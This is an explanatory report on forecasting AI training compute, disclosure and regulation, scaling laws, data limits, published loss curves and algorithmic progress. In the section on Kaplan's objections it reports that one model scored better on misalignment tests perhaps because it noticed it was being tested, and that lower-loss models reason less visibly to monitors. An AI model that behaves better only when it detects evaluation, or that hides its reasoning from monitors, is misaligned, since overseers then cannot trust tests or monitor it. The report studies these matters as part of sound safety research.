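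Some outsiders had guessed higher. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalled an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models. The guess assumed that the model used about 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion in all:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ **3.0 × 10^26 FLOP**

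After McCandlish's statement, Nesov lowered the assumptions to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ **7.3 × 10^25 FLOP**

Together, these two modest changes cut the total to about a quarter. The number of parameters affects the total twice, because a larger model is also trained on more data when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. Nesov had partly inferred the model's size from Anthropic's profit margins, which also depend on how efficiently the chips run. With a lower guess for that efficiency, the smaller model fit the same margins. The original estimate was therefore consistent with the financial evidence but probably several times too high.

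Extending the industry's trend would have led to a similar mistake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Two years of growth at 4.3-fold a year would raise that to 4 × 10^26, above the limit that McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 models.

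Estimates for Anthropic's largest models have not been refuted. In the spring of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* guessed that Mythos might use about 800 billion parameters per token. At that size, a run would reach 10^26 FLOP after 21 trillion tokens and 10^27 after 208 trillion. McCandlish said only "most" models, and Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable could both be exceptions. A developer releases more small and mid-sized models than giant ones, so a claim about most models doesn't limit the size of the largest run, which is the one used to track compute trends.

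McCandlish also gave no totals for individual models and no full account of what Anthropic had counted. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is still unclear whether it includes the computation used to write synthetic training data, or to train a larger model whose outputs taught a smaller one. If one model continues the training of another, the total also depends on whether Anthropic counted the earlier training. The number format, which affects how operations convert into chip time, is also unknown.

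At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in use at the end of 2025, which could do that much in two and a half days. Most of the company's compute must have gone elsewhere, perhaps partly to the models that McCandlish's "most" leaves out. McCandlish's statement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic needs little compute, and a company's total supply is a poor guide to the size of any one run.

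If the statement is right, forecasters who filled Anthropic's gaps with typical industry figures overestimated the training compute of most of its models and underestimated how much capability Anthropic got from each operation. The error in the worked example ran the other way, because the missing runs were larger than the published ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

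### Why developers publish or withhold

McCandlish acknowledged that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that disclosure would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat. A rival that knows a model's training compute and performance can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. If those methods are much better than its own, the rival knows there is something worth finding. A model's size also gives customers and competitors a clue to what it costs to run.

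Investors give developers a reason to publish. A huge training run suggests that a company can obtain chips and use them, and OpenAI mentioned using more than 100,000 GPUs when it released GPT-6 Astra. A small run can also impress investors if the model is strong, because it suggests that the company uses compute efficiently. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when McCandlish made the statement, so a reputation for efficiency was valuable. But a company in that position can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, which makes an outright falsehood less likely.

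Regulation can give developers a reason to withhold compute figures just above a legal threshold and to disclose figures below it. Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for California's rules, but since June 2026 it had recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently. An argument for rules that would bind the speaker's own company is unusual and deserves some extra credence, although this one also makes Anthropic look efficient.

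One developer's disclosure can prompt another's. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But the developer that publishes still chooses what to measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI tested its models on a dataset drawn from its own code, and discuss what further data would help outsiders interpret the result.

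A developer's motives determine what its silence means. Suppose that a forecaster considers a new model equally likely to have had a large or a small training run, and that the developer publishes nothing. If it wants to impress investors with its size, it might publish 60% of its large totals and 20% of its small ones. Silence then has a probability of 40% after a large run and 80% after a small one:

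P(large | silence) = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = **1/3**

If the developer instead wants to avoid regulators' attention and publishes 20% of its large totals and 60% of its small ones, the same calculation gives a 2/3 probability that an unpublished total is large. A forecaster who doesn't know the motive may have to leave the probability near one half.

Economists argue that companies won't stay silent for long if everyone knows they want to look big. The company with the largest training run will publish its figures. Observers will then lower their estimates for the silent companies, which gives the next largest a reason to publish too, and so on down to the smallest. This argument holds only if publishing does a company no harm and everyone agrees on which figures look good. Neither is true here, so a forecaster can't assume that every silent developer is hiding something embarrassing.

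The same reasoning applies to McCandlish's choice of words. Suppose that before the statement a forecaster gave a 70% chance that at least one Claude model released in 2026 had passed 10^26 FLOP. If none had, Anthropic would probably have said "all", so give "most" a probability of 20% in that case. If at least one had, give it 50%, with silence making up the rest. Then

P(at least one above | "most") = (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ **85%**

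These inputs are invented, but any forecaster who thinks Anthropic is more likely to say "most" when there are exceptions should adjust their estimates in this direction. The statement can therefore lower estimates for the typical Claude model while making a very large one somewhat more likely. Anthropic's motives affect what a forecaster infers about the exceptions, but not whether the statement is true of most Claude models.

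*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with safety. Companies don't usually make structured, standardized claims that outsiders could verify, so an auditor may have little to check. A statement about "most" models is also hard to verify if it doesn't list the models or explain how they were counted.

### What the law makes developers report

Governments already receive some of the missing information. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the extra duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. They must also keep technical documentation of training time and computational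 resources, which the Act suggests measuring in floating-point operations. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the documents but must protect trade secrets.

The public gets much less information. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content and the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's presence on that list suggests that it passed 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much, and the Commission can also add models on other grounds. The Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data as well as compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning, so a total under EU rules could be higher than the one a developer announces.

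California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill before it passed by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. According to the National Law Review's summary, large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services risk assessments, by default every three months. All developers of covered models must publish transparency reports and tell the office about safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases.

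None of these duties requires a developer to publish its training compute. According to the bill's text in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, developers submit summaries of the risks from internal use confidentially, and the state's public-records law doesn't cover these summaries or the incident reports. California officials may therefore learn about a model months before the public does, but SB 53 doesn't shorten the delay for outside forecasters.

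If Anthropic counts compute as California does, most of its 2026 models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and that the threshold kept an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) anticipated part of this problem and recommended that regulators update their thresholds as the technology changes and combine them with other measures.

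Others want governments to get more information earlier. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes telling governments before a training run starts how long it should take and how much compute and data it will use, so that governments can compare these plans with the capabilities the developer expects. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's current approach as relying on companies to disclose evidence about risk and on public bodies to verify it. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that would go further, with mandatory standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment.

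Ritchie and her colleagues want developers to publish training compute directly, arguing that the companies already track the figures and could release them at once. One reader, Kevin Lacker, objected that companies would count in different ways. This is a fair point, since even a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts it as two and makes no adjustment for number format. Developers could remove most of the ambiguity by publishing each model's total with the training stages it covers, the number format and the date training ended. The date would also let outsiders measure the delay before release.

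## Training data and scaling laws

More compute improves a language model only if the developer also has enough text to train it on. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts pretraining loss from a model's size and the amount of data. Forecasters use it to estimate how much text a larger run would need and how far its loss would fall.

### The scaling law of 2022

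The best-known law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this equation to the results:

**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

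With a fixed budget of C operations, a larger model leaves less compute for text, because C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the equation and finding the value of N with the lowest loss gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, moving a little compute from size to data, or back, no longer helps. Solving for each quantity gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both N and D grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times the compute should then use 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as many tokens.

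In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended that 10 times the compute go to 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

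DeepMind tested the new advice with a model called Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of compute, but it had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

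### The corrected fit and later practice

DeepMind's advice was sound, but its published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts, and found that the published equation fitted them badly. DeepMind's paper had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped too early because DeepMind's team averaged the errors instead of adding them up. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop explains why one reported interval, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

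| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

The original constants in DeepMind's 2022 equation imply that a run should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which is inconsistent with the 20 used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. A forecaster who used the 2022 equation would therefore have overestimated the text needed for a given amount of compute by nearly a factor of two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the assumptions behind the Chinchilla rule and found that it holds up well.

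With the corrected constants, the equation gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 (1.817 + 0.050 for size + 0.132 for data) and Chinchilla a loss of 1.974 (1.817 + 0.081 for size + 0.075 for data). Gopher was so large that its limited size added little to its loss, and most of its avoidable loss came from too little training text.

The equation implies that, without better methods, ten times the compute reduces the avoidable loss by only about a third, even when the compute is split optimally between model size and training data. Halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

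Developers no longer aim for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they deliberately train some small models on far more text than that goal calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. Even the large Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better.

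Text quality may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their loss, because the models learned from different texts. Newer text collections reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. However, these runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used about 90 million times as much. A filter that helps a tiny model might help a huge one less, because the huge model needs so much text that its developer can't discard most of it.

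### How much text is left

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion in 2024, which is growth of roughly 2.6 times a year. Leading developers now rarely publish token counts, and Vladimir Nesov's two guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 models differed by almost a factor of three.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on good text more than once. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, so these forecasts can change a lot.

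The scaling law allows a rough update. Training on all D tokens in the stock, at r tokens per parameter, takes 6D²/r FLOP. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Astra in September 2026 and assumes that the compute used by the largest run keeps growing 4.3-fold a year.

| Stock of text (tokens) | Run-out date at 20 tokens per parameter | Run-out date at 60 tokens per parameter |
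|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | Mid-2027 | Late 2026 |
| 300 trillion | Early 2029 | Spring 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion | Autumn 2030 | Late 2029 |

The required compute rises with the square of the stock, so ten times as much text supports a run 100 times as large. At the current pace, however, developers increase training compute 100-fold in just over three years. The dates in the table are based on all training compute going to pretraining. If half of it goes to reinforcement learning, each date is about six months later.

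These dates apply only to the largest training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, which is 6% of the central estimate of the stock. Anthropic says it used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models.

Progress in pretraining wouldn't stop when the text ran out, because a developer could still enlarge the model. With unlimited text, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by 34%. With the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the corrected equation gives a cut of 28% for the first tenfold increase after the text runs out, 18% for the second and 10% for the third. In a forecast, progress would therefore slow gradually over several years. These figures extrapolate the equation far beyond the data used to fit it, in which the largest model had 16 billion parameters.

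### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers can also have models write training text, called synthetic data, but errors can build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the unfiltered output of the one before, the models get worse and lose the rarer parts of the original data. Filtering can prevent much of this where a computer can check the output, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a proof. History essays and legal advice are much harder to check, so synthetic data probably extends the supply of training data more for code and mathematics than for other subjects.

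Reinforcement learning mostly avoids the need for more human text because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Developers instead need tasks that can be scored reliably. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, and that a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model bad behaviour. The supply of these tasks can therefore run short too, but nobody has published an estimate of it comparable to the one for text.

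The argument that a shortage of training data will soon slow AI progress is weaker than it was in 2022. It depended on progress coming mainly from pretraining on ever more human text, but much of the recent progress came from elsewhere. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 also show no sign of a shortage so far.

### The two loss curves

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every token in a text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

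In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models on company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. If the losses are per token, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%.

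Cotra and Denain found that, excluding the unreleased model, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

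Part of the bend could be measurement error. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If it doesn't, the change could distort the early part of the curve but wouldn't explain a drop in 2026. Toby Ord raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

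A real drop could also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fast pace won't last, because it came from clearing a backlog.

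This disagreement shifts the forecast by more than a year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in February 2027 at the fast rate, but not until spring 2028 at the old one.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's curve. 机器之心 gives 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Three unreleased models scored 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

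机器之心 describes this curve as much steeper in 2026, but that depends on which models are included. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It fell at nearly the same rate between the public models Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, by 0.013 in the seven months from April to November, or 0.022 a year. Ending with the November internal model instead gives 0.043 a year, but this exaggerates the speed-up because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. Among the internal models alone, loss did fall quickly, by 0.013 in three months, but three points over one autumn are weak evidence of a trend. The curve also reflects the delay before release, since an internal model had almost reached Fable 5.2's loss by August, about three months before Fable 5.2 came out.

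Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's 0.237 therefore doesn't mean that its models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. Repetitive code, for example, is easier to predict than varied code, so it gives a lower loss. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.8 per token is the same as 0.2 per character. Changing the units also rescales the slope, so a forecaster can't compare 0.156 a year at OpenAI with 0.043 at Anthropic. Units don't affect when a loss curve bends or how many times faster loss falls afterward, but the test text could.

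### Does lower loss mean more capability?

Kaplan's main evidence against relying on loss is a set of models whose losses and capabilities don't match. The table gives his loss and AECI figures, as reported by 机器之心. AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The last column gives the public index scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public index |
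|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, yet the last scores more than 10 points above the first. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores about 10 points lower. Both patterns also appear in the public index, where the 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) don't overlap. The patterns therefore don't come from how Anthropic built its own version of the index.

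Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the 22 AECI points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to a time horizon about 20 times as long, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning.

Loss predicts capability better when the later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 came before OpenAI applied its new reasoning training to its main GPT models, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score. Anthropic's seven most recent models, from Fable 5 to the November internal model, also rank in almost the same order by loss as by AECI. The only exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower AECI score (175.8 versus 177.4). But the later models probably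 also had better reinforcement learning, so the ranking can't show how much of the gain came from lower loss.

Loss and index scores also follow different trends over time. Epoch AI found that the best index score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. According to nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, OpenAI's models drove that speed-up while their loss was almost flat. In 2026, loss fell several times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a given drop in loss always brings the same gain in capability, and a flat loss curve is poor evidence that AI progress has stalled.

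### Pachocki's case and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki proposes that developers use loss to agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He starts his argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by describing most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a system to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a computer can store a text in fewer bits if it can guess what comes next. On this view, loss measures the source of a model's abilities, while benchmarks measure some of the results.

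Loss also has practical advantages over benchmarks, which become useless once models answer nearly everything correctly. Loss can keep falling for much longer, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which may give them early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. But people could not tell from the loss alone which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted this.

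Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: companies are hard to compare, loss is far removed from evaluations that people can act on, progress outside pretraining is left out, and the floor (E in the scaling law) is unknown. If OpenAI's floor is 0.7, Astra 6.2 has 0.06 of avoidable loss left, but if the floor is 0.4, it has 0.36.

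Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate. According to 机器之心, he argues that a developer could raise its measured loss by changing the end of the training schedule or the training objective, without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by the deception. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Developers have no reason to inflate their losses in this way today, so the published curves are probably more trustworthy than curves published under a limit would be.

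Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour gave scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. He grants that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures taken after all training is complete.

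Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposed limit as part of a broader agreement. But they think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. If they are right, that milestone could arrive without any further fall in loss, and a forecast based on the loss curve would give too late a date for it.

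## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers usually measure improvements in AI methods by the compute they save. Let F(c, t) be the least training compute that reaches capability c with the methods available at date t. Algorithmic progress over one year is then

**F(c, t) ÷ F(c, t + 1)**

If reaching a capability took 10^25 FLOP of training compute last year and takes 2 × 10^24 this year, algorithmic progress was 5-fold. This progress includes improvements in training data, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead.

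A second measure keeps the compute fixed and records how much capability rises. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how much capability extra compute buys. Suppose that

**C = k ln F + b**

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. An improvement of Δb then raises capability by Δb at the same compute, or divides the compute needed for the same capability by e^(Δb/k). When k is small, compute buys little capability, so matching even a modest improvement in methods would take a great deal of it.

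Effective compute is training compute times the gain from better methods, so the two growth rates multiply. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 12.9-fold. If methods improve 6-fold, it grows 25.8-fold. After three years, the second forecast is eight times the first.

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of using a model to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 13-fold a year since 2023, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers rather than better algorithms.

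### The first estimates

Early work measured algorithmic progress in image classifiers. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, halved about every 16 months, which is a 68% improvement in efficiency a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) warned that such estimates could vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers chose an easy or a difficult performance target. Even old methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods seem to add little.

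*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard source for estimates of algorithmic progress in language models. They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets, and fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and amount of data gave better performance each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The uncertainty interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

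This model assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with excellent methods may outperform others with a modest amount of data. If so, more data will seem to help less than it does, and the model will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The bias is reversed if the developers with the best methods also use the most data.

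The 2024 study's exponent for data was about 0.04, while experiments that hold methods fixed give 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so Whitfill calculates that it could be nine times too high on a logarithmic scale. Correcting for that would reduce 3-fold progress a year to 1.13-fold. This is a first-pass figure, because the two exponents could also differ for other reasons, such as model size. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year, but the method's estimates ranged from 16.5% to 93% when data and methods were moderately correlated.

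### Building the capabilities index

Tracking newer models requires a measure that includes the later stages of training. Benchmarks do, but most are useful for only a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale with this equation:

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

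Researchers can compare models from different years when the benchmarks they took overlap. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are, and the new model's score on the hard test then helps show how difficult that test is. With enough such links, researchers can place models that never took the same test on the same scale.

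Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. They then found the values of C, D and α that best fitted all the scores at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The fit didn't use the models' release dates or training compute, so the fitted values can serve as independent evidence about the effect of compute.

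Epoch AI's public capabilities index uses the same equation but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version gives each model a probability distribution and reports its mean with a 90% interval. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but different slopes, so a model that improved from 140 to 150 would be expected to rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

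A model's index score can change when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because the program fits all the results together. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that developers may publish only their best results, so the group runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks, so *Over eight months of progress in two* cautions against comparing that version's scores directly with the public ones.

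### The estimate of sixfold a year

To get from capability scores to algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues first estimated k, the effect of compute on capability. They used Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 model families. Each family has four models of different sizes, made with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

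They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each model's capability, which leaves b. Among models that were the most capable at release, b rose by 0.297 a year:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ **6-fold a year**

The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which better methods account for about 0.3, or a little over half. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.3-fold trend in Epoch AI's database.

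The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They were more suspicious of its result but had no strong reason to leave it out. All three families come from one developer, so the table may still understate the uncertainty about other developers' models.

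They also estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, which gave only 2.7-fold a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20-fold, but it has trouble separating their effects because compute rose over time. Looking for later models that used less compute to match an earlier one gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10.

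These direct comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating this fivefold reduction as one month of algorithmic progress would give a yearly rate of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

The capability scores held up better than their conversion into compute. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks and repeated the fit 100 times, the best models' yearly improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the runs. The scores also predicted METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85). Ho and colleagues then compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't, to look for signs that developers had trained for particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress,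 and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### What the measured gains consist of

The calculation above assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models, switching one component at a time between old and new methods, and measuring how much compute each change saved. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold because some of them overlapped.

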